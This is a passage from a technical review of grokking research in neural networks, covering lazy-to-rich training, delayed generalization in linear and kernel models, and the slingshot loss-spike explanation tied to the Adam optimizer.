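A = yᵀKy / (‖K‖ ‖y‖²),

where y lists the answers and K now stands for the table of kernel values between all pairs of examples. The alignment is high when examples with similar answers also have similar gradients.

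Kumar and colleagues varied the match between the kernel K and the answers, without changing the inputs or the output scale, by using K's eigenvectors as the answers. A lazy network learns each eigenvector independently, at a speed proportional to its eigenvalue. The network generalized at once on the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, grokked on the 70th, and failed on the 100th. In the polynomial task, a small ε made the initial kernel less suitable and lengthened the delay. It also lowered the final test loss, because the network had to learn better features.

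The output scale also controlled grokking in the one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues. Starting from a run with a long delay, Kumar and colleagues raised the weight decay from 1 to 5, and the delay disappeared. Raising the output scale from 0.5 to 1.4 then brought it back. They suggest that weight decay shortens the delay by forcing the kernel to change, and cite a proof by other researchers that the kernel changes at a rate proportional to the weight decay. This would explain the inverse relation between delay and weight decay that Liu and colleagues measured, although the explanation based on shrinking weights predicts the same relation.

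### When the lazy phase ends

Lyu and colleagues calculated how long the lazy phase lasts, which the polynomial analysis doesn't predict, for networks that start with large weights and train with a small weight decay λ. They set the starting weights by multiplying a fixed set of weights w̄₀ by a large number α. They assume that multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^L, as in a simple network with L layers.

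This assumption raises a difficulty for *Omnigrok*'s Goldilocks zone. If all the weights of such a network double, its highest logit stays the highest, so the network can represent the same classifier at any norm. The norm must therefore matter through its effect on training.

Lyu and colleagues show that weight decay shrinks the weights during the lazy phase but hardly changes their direction:

w(t) ≈ α e^(−λt) w̄₀.

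The factor α e^(−λt) has the same role as the output scale in the earlier example. While it is large, a tiny change in direction is enough to fit the training data, and the network remains lazy. It falls to 1 at the time

t = (ln α) / λ.

Dividing this time by the learning rate gives the number of steps. The result closely resembles the *Omnigrok* delay formula, but it also explains the threshold as the point where the linear approximation stops being accurate.

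Lyu and colleagues prove that, for any constant c between 0 and 1, the network still matches the kernel solution at time (1 − c)(ln α)/λ. At some point before (1 + c)(ln α)/λ, it comes close to a solution that meets the necessary conditions for the smallest norm, in regression, or the largest margin, in classification. Because c can be arbitrarily small, the share of training time taken up by the change approaches zero as α grows. This gives a mathematical reason why grokking is abrupt.

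The proof holds in the limit of very large α, and real runs follow it only roughly. For the multiplication table, with an α of 10, a weight decay of 0.0001 and a learning rate of 0.1, the formula gives about 230,000 steps, a quarter of the observed time. The proof also requires smooth activation functions, so it doesn't cover ReLU. But when Lyu and colleagues trained a ReLU network on 40% of the addition table modulo 97, larger starting weights or a smaller weight decay delayed generalization, consistent with the formula. Without weight decay, the network still reached perfect test accuracy, but no longer abruptly.

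Under the same theory, test accuracy can also fall late in training, which Lyu and colleagues call misgrokking. They demonstrated it in a linear classifier that writes each input's weight as u² − v². In the lazy phase, training finds the classifier with the largest margin for a given sum of *squared* weights, which spreads the weight over many inputs. Later, training moves towards the classifier with the largest margin for a given sum of *absolute* weights, which concentrates the weight on a few inputs.

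When only 3 of 100,000 inputs determined the answer, the late solution was better than the early one, and the classifier grokked from 256 examples. In the reverse experiment, the answer depended on a random direction involving all the inputs, and a wide gap separated the two classes. With 32 training examples, the classifier reached 100% test accuracy early but later fell to nearly 50%, the level of random guessing. Leaving the lazy phase therefore helps only if the late solution suits the task better than the early one. Unlike the ungrokking described by Varma and colleagues, this drop in accuracy can happen without any change in the training data.

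### Sliding along the solutions that fit

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove a similar result without assuming large starting weights. In an initial fast phase, a network with very small weight decay follows almost the same path as one without any, until the gradient of the training loss vanishes. Usually many sets of weights fit the data equally well and form a continuous surface. At times of order 1/λ, where λ is the strength of weight decay, weight decay moves the network along this surface in the direction that reduces the norm of the weights fastest.

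A model with two weights, u and v, shows the mechanism. Suppose its output is uv and the training data require uv = 1. Training might first reach u = 4 and v = 0.25, where the squared norm is about 16. Weight decay pulls both weights towards zero, but the training loss keeps their product close to 1. The norm can then fall only if the weights become more equal, and the difference u² − v² decays as e^(−2λt). The model ends near u = v = 1, with a squared norm of about 2. In a larger network, this kind of change in the weights can alter the outputs on unseen inputs while the outputs on the training data stay correct.

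The theorem concerns only the weights, so it doesn't imply that the solution with the smaller norm generalizes better. In misgrokking, that solution doesn't. The theorem also assumes that the weights would settle at finite values without weight decay. This excludes the usual classification tasks, since the weights keep growing under cross-entropy.

Boursier and colleagues state that, as far as they know, grokking cannot occur in regression without weight decay. That conflicts with the polynomial runs of Kumar and colleagues, and with Gromov's networks, which used squared error and no regularization. The conflict probably arises because the two sides mean different things by a fitted network. If the training gradient is exactly zero, only weight decay can move the weights. In the runs of Kumar and colleagues, the training loss was low but still falling, so the remaining error could keep changing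 the features. In their modular addition run, for instance, training accuracy was already perfect at a loss of about 0.06.

### Why lazy networks fail at modular addition

Many kinds of network memorize modular addition before they generalize, which suggests that the task itself is hard for lazy training. In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) trace the difficulty to the task's use of arbitrary symbols, which could all be renamed without making training easier or harder.

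The initial kernel of a wide network therefore depends only on whether two pairs share a number in the same position. By this measure, 3 + 5 is no more similar to 4 + 4, which has the same answer, than to 4 + 6, which doesn't. The pairs that are more similar to 3 + 5, such as 3 + 6 and 2 + 5, never have the same answer as it, because each answer occurs only once in every row and column of the addition table.

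A kernel learner trained on n examples can only produce combinations of n fixed functions. If it learned the true table well, it would have to learn every renamed version equally well, and combinations of n functions can't approximate that many different tables unless n is large. Mohamadi and colleagues use this argument to prove that a learner trained on less than some constant fraction of the p² pairs has an expected squared error at least half that of a model that always outputs zero. They also prove that the kernels of moderately wide networks can fit the training data in a version of the task where the network judges whether a proposed answer is right.

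The renaming symmetry also applies to rich training, so it can't be the whole obstacle. A rich network has an advantage because its functions aren't fixed in advance. Mohamadi and colleagues measure its complexity by the size of its largest single weight, which they link to the solutions that Adam tends to find. On the order of p^(5/3) examples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for a two-layer network to generalize if it fits the training data with nearly the largest possible margin relative to this size.

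| | Examples needed, out of p² | Share of the table as p grows |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed kernel | proportional to p² | constant |
| Network with a near-maximal margin | about p^(5/3) | falls as 1/p^(1/3) |

The share falls to a tenth only when the prime grows a thousandfold, so the theorem separates the two regimes much more clearly for huge primes than for the primes around 100 used in most experiments. The theorem also gives no upper limit on how long training takes to find a solution with a large margin.

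Measurements of the kernel support the proposed order of events. In two-layer networks, Mohamadi and colleagues found that the kernel changed very little before the network fitted its training data and far more afterwards. The same happened in a one-layer transformer. With smaller starting weights, training and test accuracy rose together, but the networks took longer to generalize. Shrinking the starting weights therefore removed the delay by slowing memorization, so doing this has little practical use.

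The argument about lazy networks has a gap because its lower bound applies to squared error, and a network can have a large squared error while still giving the right answer its highest score every time. Mohamadi and colleagues conjecture that kernel learners also have low accuracy, but leave the proof to future work.

### Which features emerge

The change from lazy to rich training doesn't by itself determine what a network learns. For modular addition, researchers disagree even about the details of the final weights. Gromov reported that gradient descent finds weights that match his cosine formula, but Mohamadi and colleagues write that it did not seem to do so in their experiments with the same architecture.

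Tian derives the features from the gradient that reaches the hidden layer after the output layer has fitted the data. While the hidden neurons hardly affect one another, each one's input weights w climb an energy function,

E(w) = ½ ‖Yᵀσ(Xw)‖²,

where X contains the inputs, Y the answers with their average subtracted, and σ is the activation function. The energy is high when the neuron's output correlates strongly with the answers. For addition with an odd modulus and squaring neurons, every peak of this function is a wave with a single frequency. All the peaks are equally high, so the starting weights must decide which frequency a neuron learns.

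If the neurons kept learning independently, many could learn the same feature. In Tian's last stage, neurons with similar outputs push each other apart, and the gradient concentrates on features the network still lacks. The analysis also explains why very wide networks stay lazy. The gradient that builds features weakens as the number of neurons grows and vanishes at infinite width.

Tian concludes that lazy memorization has to come first, because it supplies a useful gradient. This can't be true of all networks, because Mohamadi and colleagues trained some from very small initial weights, and those generalized as they fitted the data. Tian's results also suggest speeding up the process by starting the output weights at zero, so that the first gradients already carry information about the answers. In deeper networks with little data, this made learning up to ten times faster.

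Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) ask in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* whether the features appear gradually or abruptly. They use a method from the physics of phase transitions, such as the condensation of water vapour. When vapour is compressed, droplets form and coexist with the remaining vapour for a while, rather than all the vapour gradually becoming denser until it is liquid.

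In their theory, the neurons correspond to the vapour. At first, every neuron's weights fluctuate around values that carry no specific information about the task. Beyond a critical point, some neurons jump to a useful feature while the rest stay as they were, and later the rest change too. Adding data, reducing training noise or narrowing the network can each move it past the critical point.

Rubin and colleagues tested this on ensembles of 200 networks that learned a cubic function of 150 inputs. As the noise was reduced, the networks began to learn the cubic part at a threshold, which was sharper in larger networks. They learned it from 3,000 examples, whereas in theory infinitely wide networks, whose features are fixed, would need about 500,000.

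The work of Rubin and colleagues is evidence that features can appear abruptly, but it doesn't explain the grokking delay. They study networks trained to equilibrium, and vary the noise, the data or the width instead of the training time. Their calculation for modular addition uses the whole addition table, so there are no unseen pairs, and they acknowledge that their approximation removes the gap between training and test performance.

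### Delays outside the transition

The main evidence against lazy-to-rich training as a universal cause comes from Kumar and colleagues themselves. When they trained the transformer of Nanda and colleagues with AdamW, it departed early from its linear approximation but still grokked. They attribute the departure to weight decay and conclude that the change from lazy to rich training is sufficient but not necessary for grokking. The transformer of Mohamadi and colleagues stayed close to its initial kernel until it had memorized the data, but they trained it with plain gradient descent and almost no regularization. The lazy phase seems to depend on the optimizer and the weight decay, and the best-known transformer runs used settings that shorten it.

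The output scale still controlled the delay in the AdamW runs, possibly because features can change slowly without being fixed. The delay would then depend on how fast they change, not on whether the network was ever strictly lazy. This weaker version of the explanation covers more experiments, but without the exact kernel solution on which the proofs rely.

Grokking also occurs in models whose features can't change. Miller and colleagues found it in linear regression, which is linear in its weights and so has no rich phase to enter. The delay there must arise from training on fixed features.

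## Delayed generalization in linear models and kernel machines

A linear model only multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so it has no circuits that could compete. In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) solved the equations for training such a model almost completely. They conclude that the late jump in its test accuracy is an artifact of how researchers count correct answers.

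### Two losses and one cut-off

In their set-up, a "teacher" with fixed random weights labels random inputs, and a "student" learns to imitate it from N examples with d inputs each. The student's error depends only on the difference between its weights and the teacher's. Gradient descent on the squared error shrinks this difference separately along d independent directions. Along a direction in which the training inputs have variance ν, it shrinks as e^(−2ηνt), where η is the learning rate. In new data, every direction has variance 1. The losses are therefore approximately

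training loss = average of ν e^(−4ηνt)

test loss = average of e^(−4ηνt),

where both averages run over the d directions. The student learns slowly along directions in which the training inputs hardly vary. Because of the factor ν, these directions add little to the training loss, but they count fully towards the test loss.

An example with invented numbers needs only two directions, with variances of 1 and 0.01. If the learning rate is 0.01 and the student starts equally wrong in both, the losses (as sums) are

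training loss = e^(−0.04t) + 0.01 e^(−0.0004t)

test loss = e^(−0.04t) + e^(−0.0004t).

The task is regression, so accuracy needs a definition. Levi and colleagues follow *Omnigrok* and count an answer as correct if its squared error is below a cut-off ε. The errors follow a bell curve, so accuracy depends only on the loss, and it reaches about 95% when the loss falls to ε/4. A cut-off of 0.08 gives these values:

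| Step | Training loss | Test loss | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 2.00 | 22% | 16% |
| 200 | 0.0096 | 0.92 | 99.6% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 0.0067 | 0.67 | 99.9% | 27% |
| 5,000 | 0.0014 | 0.14 | 100% | 56% |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.018 | 100% | 96% |

Training accuracy reaches 95% at step 114, and test accuracy reaches it at step 9,780. The test loss falls by 0.04% per step from about step 200, so the student does not change abruptly at step 9,780. Most of the rise in test accuracy occurs between steps 1,000 and 10,000, which looks like a jump on a logarithmic axis.

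The training and test losses decay at different speeds at first, but once the fast term has vanished, both shrink at the same rate, with the test loss 100 times larger. For any strict cut-off, the delay is therefore the time the test loss takes to fall by a factor of 100, which is ln(100)/0.0004, or about 11,500 steps.

The full model behaves in the same way. If r is the ratio d/N and is below 1, the late test loss exceeds the training loss by a factor of 1/(1 − √r)². For a very strict cut-off, the delay is

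ln(1/(1 − √r)) / (2η(1 − √r)²).

At a learning rate of 0.01, this is about 41 steps for r = 0.1 and about 56,000 for r = 0.9. The delay grows without limit as the number of examples falls towards the number of inputs. With fewer examples than inputs, the training data don't vary in some directions, and without weight decay the student never learns those directions. A linear model can thus reproduce both a critical dataset size and a steep increase in the delay just above it.

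Levi and colleagues also reinterpret large starting weights as a stricter cut-off for squared error. In their model, multiplying the student's starting weights by α has the same effect as dividing the cut-off by (1 + α²)/2, so tripling the weights is equivalent to dividing the cut-off by five.

The word "artifact" describes the suddenness better than the delay. When r is 0.9, the late test loss is about 380 times the training loss, and changing the definition of accuracy cannot remove that gap. The model's test loss can never rise, because it falls at a rate of 4η times the training loss, whereas the test loss in the division run of Power and colleagues rose for about 100,000 steps.

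### Directions the data do not reach

When there are fewer weights than examples, only the teacher's weights fit the training data perfectly, so the student has no memorizing solution. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) study the opposite case in *To Grok Grokking*, using ridge regression (linear regression with weight decay) with many more weights than examples.

With n examples and m weights, the training data determine a linear model's weights in at most n directions. The training error has no gradient in the remaining directions, so the weights there keep their random starting values until weight decay removes them. These values don't affect predictions on the training data, but they add noise to predictions on new inputs. Each step multiplies the weights in these directions by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. It multiplies the error in the directions that the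 data cover by at most 1 − η(μ + λ), where μ is the smallest nonzero variance of the training features. If λ is much smaller than μ, training loss decays faster than test loss.

The paper proves that the model fits the training data early, generalizes poorly for a long period and eventually generalizes well. Fitting the training data takes at most A/(2ημ), and generalizing takes at least B/(4ηλ), where A and B depend only logarithmically on the size of the starting weights. Halving a small weight decay therefore doubles the lower bound on the time to generalize but hardly affects the time to fit. The paper gives tighter bounds for random Gaussian features. Its default experiment uses 100 examples, 1,000 features, a learning rate of 1 and a weight decay of 0.0001. With these settings, the training error should fall below 0.01 within about 1,500 steps, while the test error should stay above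 0.01 for at least 12,000 steps.

This is a rigorous counterpart, with fixed features, to the delay formulas of *Omnigrok* and of Lyu and colleagues. However, "generalization" means little in the default experiment. The teacher's weights have a norm of 1 and each feature has a variance of 1/1,000, so a model that always outputs zero has an expected squared error of 0.001, a tenth of the threshold. The student therefore gets below the threshold as its random starting weights decay, whether or not it has learned anything from the teacher. The theorem also covers harder cases, but requires many more examples for them.

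Xu, Vardi and Safran found the same dependence on weight decay, data and starting weights in a two-layer ReLU network with both layers trained. The target was the zero function, so here too training only had to remove the effect of the starting weights.

Dataset size also had a different effect than in the original observations by Power and colleagues. In the ridge experiments, a smaller training set lengthened the delay by making the network fit sooner. In the original observations, the time to fit hardly changed and generalization came much later.

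### Classification near the edge of separability

*Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai, 2024) removed the adjustable cut-off by studying classification, where the sign of the output gives the predicted class. Each example has one input that identifies its class exactly and d inputs that contain only noise. The model is logistic regression, a linear model trained with cross-entropy, without weight decay.

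Let b be the weight on the informative input and s the list of weights on the noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ relative to the informative input, the test accuracy is

Φ(b / (σ‖s‖)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z. Perfect accuracy requires b to become infinitely large compared with the noise weights.

Whether this happens depends on whether the noise alone can classify the training examples. Wendel's theorem gives the probability that it can, which equals the chance of getting fewer than d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. When N is large, the noise can almost certainly classify the examples if d is more than half of N, and almost certainly cannot if d is less than half.

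- Above one half, b and the noise weights keep growing in proportion to each other, and test accuracy never becomes perfect.
- Below one half, the noise weights settle at finite values while b keeps growing like the logarithm of time, so test accuracy approaches 100%.

Grokking occurs when r = d/N is just below one half. The noise is then almost enough to classify the training data, so the weights on the noise settle at very large values, and they do so quickly if the noise is strong. Because b grows only logarithmically, it takes a very long time to catch up with them. In a simplified version with two training points, the test loss takes roughly exp(½ ln²(1 − 2r)) times as long as the training loss to fall to the same low level. This factor is about 14 for r = 0.45 and about 40,000 for r = 0.495.

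This model comes closer to the original curves than the regression models do. Its test loss rises before it falls. Under plain gradient descent its test accuracy improves from the start, but with Adam and r = 0.495 it first stays at chance level (50%). Beck and colleagues conjecture that grokking generally happens near critical points, where the memorizing and generalizing solutions exchange stability and training lingers near the memorizing solution before reaching the generalizing one. They point out that Power and colleagues also saw long delays when the dataset was barely large enough for generalization. But grokking can't require being near such a point, because the ridge regression of Xu, Vardi and Safran groks with ten times as many features as examples.

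A linear classifier can also generalize late when a fixed gap separates the classes. *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) attributes this to the bias, a constant that the model adds to its output. Late in training, the examples closest to the boundary dominate the gradient. If one class has more of these examples, they push the bias away from zero, which shifts the boundary. The boundary's distance from its correct position is the bias divided by the norm of the other weights. That norm grows only logarithmically, so the error shrinks very slowly.

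In a two-dimensional experiment, the effect appeared only on test points very close to the boundary. The inputs filled a square with sides of length 10, and accuracy on ordinary test points reached 100% within about 100 passes through the data. Accuracy on test points within 0.01 of the boundary rose, dipped and recovered only after about 100,000 passes. On images of the handwritten digits 4 and 9, the bias of a deep network shifted as predicted, but ordinary test accuracy stayed near 100% throughout. Vedantam and colleagues acknowledge that they do not observe grokking in its usual form.

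### Fitting, learning the feature and answering correctly

Gning and Dohmatob also combine one informative input with many noisy ones, but make the informative input weak. Its value is +ε or −ε depending on the class, while each noise input has a variance of 1. The model gives the informative input the weight u × v, a product of two trainable numbers, and each noise input an ordinary weight. θ = εuv measures the informative input's contribution to the answer, and it rises towards 1 without weight decay.

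The noise weights adjust quickly and fit most of the training labels. θ grows slowly because the signal is weak, and because u grows in proportion to v and v in proportion to u. It follows an S-shaped curve on a time scale of

1 / (2ε(1 − d/n)),

where n is the number of examples and d the number of noise inputs. With 400 examples, 360 noise inputs and ε = 0.01, this is 500 units of training time. Making the starting value of θ ten times smaller adds 500 × ln(10), or about 1,150 units, to the delay.

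Even when θ is large, the noise weights can cause errors on new data. With 360 noise inputs, θ has to reach 0.83 before test accuracy reaches 95%, and with 395 it has to reach 0.94. Near d = n, high test accuracy can therefore come long after the model has learned most of the useful feature.

Weight decay has almost the opposite effect here as in ridge regression. The model groks without it, and too much prevents grokking. In the example with 360 noise inputs, a weight decay of 0.001 eventually drives θ to zero, because the penalty outweighs the benefit of such a weak signal. Weight decay helps in ridge regression because the harmful weights lie in directions the data don't reach, but there are no such directions when there are fewer noise inputs than examples.

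### Gaussian processes and recursive feature machines

Miller and colleagues needed very particular conditions to make linear regression grok. They trained on two points and gave the model x², x³ and sin(100x) as well as the input x, although x alone was enough for the task. The weight on x started at 0.0005, and the other three weights started at 0.9. Training accuracy was clearly ahead of validation accuracy from about step 20 to step 1,000, and the two were similar by about step 2,000. Validation accuracy did not always reach 100%, and the model did not grok without weight decay.

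Miller and colleagues' Gaussian processes grokked from ordinary starting values. A Gaussian process predicts a new input's label from the labels of similar training inputs, and a formula called a kernel defines similarity. Training adjusted the kernel's length scale, which sets how close two inputs must be to count as similar. The models generalized late on a simple one-dimensional task and on a parity task with three relevant inputs and 37 irrelevant ones. When the researchers removed the complexity penalty from the training objective, the delayed generalization disappeared.

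"Grokking Beyond Neural Networks" proposes that grokking can occur in any model whose training balances error against complexity. This covers ridge regression, but Levi, Beck and Bar-Sinai found grokking in unregularized models, so a complexity penalty isn't necessary. The Gaussian processes in "Grokking Beyond Neural Networks" also don't learn with fixed features, because changing the length scale changes the kernel.

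Miller and colleagues also added random bits to the inputs of six arithmetic tasks modulo 7 and trained a network with one hidden layer. The delay grew roughly exponentially as the number of added bits increased from 10 to 40. This connects the linear models to networks, because irrelevant inputs make it easy for both to fit the training data without learning the rule.

Mallinar and colleagues tested recursive feature machines on modular arithmetic, the kind of task on which grokking was first reported. These machines are kernel methods that learn features without a neural network, by repeatedly re-estimating which combinations of inputs affect the answer. Xu, Vardi and Safran summarize the work as showing that the machines grok modular arithmetic, so neither neural networks nor gradient descent is essential to grokking. According to Gning and Dohmatob, the machines generalize as their learned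 features take on a block-circulant structure. In a circulant block, each row repeats the row above it shifted by one place, a pattern that resembles the rows of an addition table.

### From linear models to transformers

Test accuracy can rise late even in linear models, so a late rise is not by itself evidence of a new circuit or of a change from lazy to rich training. Linear models also account for several features of the original observations, including the steep dependence on dataset size, the inverse relation between delay and weight decay, and grokking without weight decay, though no single model accounts for all three.

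The threshold effect alone can't explain the transformer runs. If the jump in test accuracy came only from counting correct answers, test loss should fall steadily during the plateau, as it does in the teacher-student model. Test loss instead rose in the division run and stayed high in the main run of Nanda and colleagues, although their restricted loss was already falling. Accuracy in these experiments also depends only on which logit is highest, so researchers don't choose a cut-off.

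The larger difference is in the task. In the linear models, the useful feature is present from the start, either as an input or as a direction in the weights, and training only has to give it enough weight or remove noise. In modular addition, the network receives arbitrary symbols and has to construct sines and cosines from them. Fixed features work poorly on this task, as Mohamadi and colleagues' lower bound on squared error shows. Gning and Dohmatob acknowledge that their model leaves out the search for the relevant feature, and name it as the next problem to study.

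The linear analysis could still describe the last stage of grokking in a transformer. Once a Fourier circuit exists, its contribution to the logits has to outgrow the noise from memorized answers, much as b has to outgrow the noise weights in logistic regression. Beck and colleagues suggest applying their analysis to the features a network has learned by its last layer.

Linear models describe how a network weights existing features but leave out how it builds them. In the GrokTransfer experiments, the delay disappeared when the network received ready-made sines and cosines. It should have remained if weighting features caused most of it. This indicates that, at least in that network, most of the delay came from building the features.

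## Loss spikes in adaptive optimizers: the slingshot explanation

If building features takes up most of the delay before generalization, the timing of feature changes matters. In June 2022, Thilak and colleagues at Apple reported that in networks trained without weight decay, features change in bursts, each starting with a sudden rise in the training loss. They named this pattern the slingshot, linked grokking to it, and based their explanation on the optimizer.

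### How Adam sets the size of a step

Each Adam step is the learning rate η times m / (√v + ε), where m and v are the running averages of a weight's gradient g and of its square. Adam updates them as

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

The correction for the first steps no longer matters late in training. Thilak and colleagues used β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.98, η = 0.001 and ε = 10⁻⁸ for modular division.

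The factor η / (√v + ε) works as a separate learning rate for each weight. It grows as the gradients shrink, up to a maximum of η/ε. The maximum is 100,000 with these settings, but only 100 if ε is 0.00001. If the gradient is steady, m equals g and √v equals its size, which gives steps of the following sizes:

| Gradient | Step with ε = 0.00000001 | Step with ε = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
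| 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.0005 | 0.000001 |

With the smaller ε, a weight whose gradient has shrunk a million-fold still moves at half its original speed.

This becomes a problem when a larger gradient suddenly returns, because Adam multiplies it by a factor suited to the tiny gradients before it. In *Grokking or Glitching?*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured weight changes about 50 times larger at a loss spike than one epoch earlier. They also replaced Adam with plain gradient descent late in training, using a learning rate of 100,000. The loss spiked at about the same time as with Adam, but the network never recovered. A very large multiplier is therefore enough to produce a spike, and training can continue under Adam because Adam reduces the multiplier again.

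### One slingshot cycle

Thilak and colleagues describe a cycle that begins some time after the network has fitted its training data:

1. The norm of the last layer's weights grows rapidly. This enlarges the logits, so the cross-entropy loss keeps falling. The features, which are the outputs of the earlier layers, hardly change.
2. The network suddenly gets some training examples wrong, and the training loss spikes.
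3. The features change quickly, while the norm of the last layer levels off and the training loss fluctuates.
4. The loss settles, the norm starts growing again, and the cycle repeats.

They measured feature change as the change in a layer's output after a single training step, relative to the size of that output. They had reproduced the division run's long delay, and test accuracy typically jumped at the end of a growth phase. Liu, Cao and colleagues later saw the same pattern on this task. Test accuracy jumped at each spike and reached 100% after 500,000 training steps.

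Slingshots aren't specific to arithmetic. Thilak and colleagues also found them in several kinds of network trained on small sets of photographs, including a six-layer linear network. The training sets had only 200 to 1,000 images, too few to expect generalization, so the experiments show how common slingshots are but not whether they help networks generalize.

### The curvature argument

Thilak and colleagues hypothesized that the norm grows until the loss surface curves too sharply for Adam's steps, which then push the weights into a different region. A simpler case is plain gradient descent on a single weight x with the loss ½ax², where a is the curvature. The gradient is ax, so each step with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηa. The weight approaches the minimum only if a is below 2/η, which is 2,000 for a learning rate of 0.001. If a is above that threshold, each step takes the weight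 past the minimum to a point farther away than where it started.

For an adaptive optimizer, they considered a simplified step without running averages, in which the gradient g is divided by |g| + ε. The update becomes

x ← x · (1 − ηa / (|ax| + ε)).

Near the minimum, |ax| vanishes and the factor approaches 1 − ηa/ε. Convergence is guaranteed if

a < 2ε/η.

This is a much stricter limit, 0.00002 for the smaller ε and 0.02 for the larger one. If the curvature is 1, the weight keeps jumping across the minimum in steps of about 0.001. For a loss with many weights, the same limit applies to the largest curvature in any direction.

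Cohen and colleagues had already found that full-batch gradient descent tends to increase curvature until it reaches the stability limit. Thilak and colleagues therefore proposed that a small ε forces the network to find a very flat minimum, and that a slingshot occurs when the network hasn't found one. They measured curvature along each update direction on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and found that it peaked briefly each time the norm stopped growing.

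The timing is consistent with the curvature causing the spike, but doesn't establish that it did. Under cross-entropy, the curvature is close to zero when the network is almost certain of every training answer, and it increases when the network starts getting answers wrong. The curvature peak could therefore be a consequence of the spike. Thilak and colleagues acknowledged that they had no satisfactory theory of slingshots.

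Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, found loss spikes when they used Adam to minimize ½x², whose curvature is always 1. The loss fell smoothly and then spiked, even at learning rates far below 2, the limit for plain gradient descent. The gradient had become so small that it no longer affected v, which shrank by 1% per step. The multiplier η/√v therefore kept growing, and the spike came when it reached about 38. This matches the limit for gradient descent with the same momentum, 2(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁), which is 38 for β₁ = 0.9. When they set β₂ to 0.9, so that v followed the gradient more closely, the loss showed only small oscillations.

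These results support the emphasis on Adam's denominator, but they imply that the loss surface doesn't have to become sharper first. A slow-moving v can't be the whole explanation either, because Thilak and colleagues observed slingshots on artificial data with β₁ and β₂ both set to zero, which leaves Adam with no memory of earlier gradients.

Liu, Cao and colleagues reject the curvature explanation for slingshots. They prove that under cross-entropy the largest curvature approaches zero as the network becomes certain of the training answers, and conclude that training is then far from the stability limit. This argument is weaker than it looks, since Adam's stability limit also falls as v, its running average of squared gradients, shrinks. Their experiment on a narrow network is more convincing. More precise arithmetic removed the late spikes but left the early oscillations, which they attribute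 to curvature. They conclude that rounding errors in the loss calculation trigger the late spikes.

### Changing ε and the optimizer

If a small ε causes slingshots, a larger one should prevent them. Thilak and colleagues tested this on modular division by varying only ε. Smaller values gave more slingshots and earlier generalization. The largest value, 0.00001, gave neither slingshots nor any sign of generalization in 500,000 steps. On other arithmetic tasks, networks with slingshots also tended to generalize better than those without, although some had slingshots and did not grok.

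They also compared optimizers:

| Optimizer | Slingshots observed |
|---|---|
| Adam, AdamW, RMSProp | yes |
| Adagrad, SGD, SGD with momentum | no |

Adam, AdamW and RMSProp divide by an average of recent gradients, which can shrink. Adagrad divides by a sum over the whole run, which never decreases, and SGD (stochastic gradient descent, or gradient descent on minibatches) doesn't divide at all. The table therefore fits the idea that a shrinking denominator is needed. When the team trained the division transformer using SGD with momentum, it showed no slingshots and did not generalize in 1.5 million steps at any of three learning rates.

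Neither comparison isolates the effect of the slingshot. Raising ε also shortens every late step. If the gradients have fallen to 0.00000001, each step with an ε of 0.00001 is about 500 times shorter than with the smaller ε. At that rate, 500,000 steps cover roughly the distance of 1,000. A network might therefore fail to generalize because its weights have almost stopped changing. The same problem affects SGD, whose steps shrink in proportion to the gradient.

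Evidence from photographs is mixed. Thilak and colleagues trained vision transformers on 10,000 to 50,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The best test accuracy usually came after the slingshots began, but for some combinations of dataset size and learning rate it came earlier. Longer training might also explain late accuracy gains.

### Stable training that still generalizes

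In their appendix, Thilak and colleagues looked for ways to avoid slingshots without losing generalization. With enough weight decay, both the slingshots and the long delay disappeared, and test accuracy rose quickly. They describe these runs as stable in the main text but report in the appendix that the loss still showed instability.

A second method is more informative because it preserved the delay before generalization. They divided the last layer's weights and its input features by their norms, so that each logit became their cosine similarity divided by a fixed temperature. At a temperature of 0.25, the network trained on division generalized late and almost perfectly, without signs of instability. At lower temperatures it became unstable. Multiplication gave similar results, but on subtraction some instability appeared very late.

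This is grokking without a slingshot or weight decay, although the normalization could be counted as a form of regularization. It also suggests why large steps might matter. At a temperature of 0.25, logits must lie between −4 and 4, so the correct answer can lead by at most 8. With 97 possible answers, the training loss then can't fall below about 0.03, so some error always remains to correct. A slingshot may have a similar effect in an ordinary network by restoring gradients that have almost vanished. Thilak and colleagues thought that limiting weight growth might be the most important factor.

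The published claim is stronger than these experiments support. According to the 2022 paper, grokking without explicit regularization happens "almost exclusively" at the onset of slingshots and is absent without them. *The Slingshot Effect* (Thilak, Littwin and colleagues, 2024), the journal version, changes "almost exclusively" to "predominantly" but still says that grokking is absent without slingshots. Its abstract adds "even in the absence of explicit regularization", which extends the claim to regularized networks, where it is false.

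Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, tested the slingshot explanation more directly by removing the spikes without changing ε. They rewrote the loss calculation to avoid rounding errors and trained a transformer on addition modulo 31 with a weight decay of 1. The network grokked faster without spikes in all five runs. Its final test accuracy was 100%, compared with an average of 94% with spikes.

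They also trained a fully connected network on a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay. A single spike cut test accuracy from 61% to 23%. With the corrected loss, accuracy kept rising to 85%. Both experiments show that spikes can be harmful as well as unnecessary.

Barron and colleagues suggest that the benefit in Thilak and colleagues' experiments came from layer normalization. When layer normalization comes before the last layer, enlarging the weights in earlier layers doesn't change the logits, but a step of the same size turns those weights through a smaller angle. A spike that enlarges them would therefore have the same effect as accidentally lowering the learning rate. This would explain why spikes help some networks and damage others. However, Barron and colleagues did not test the corrected loss on the modular division setup where Thilak and colleagues found the link.

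### Slingshots in sparse parity

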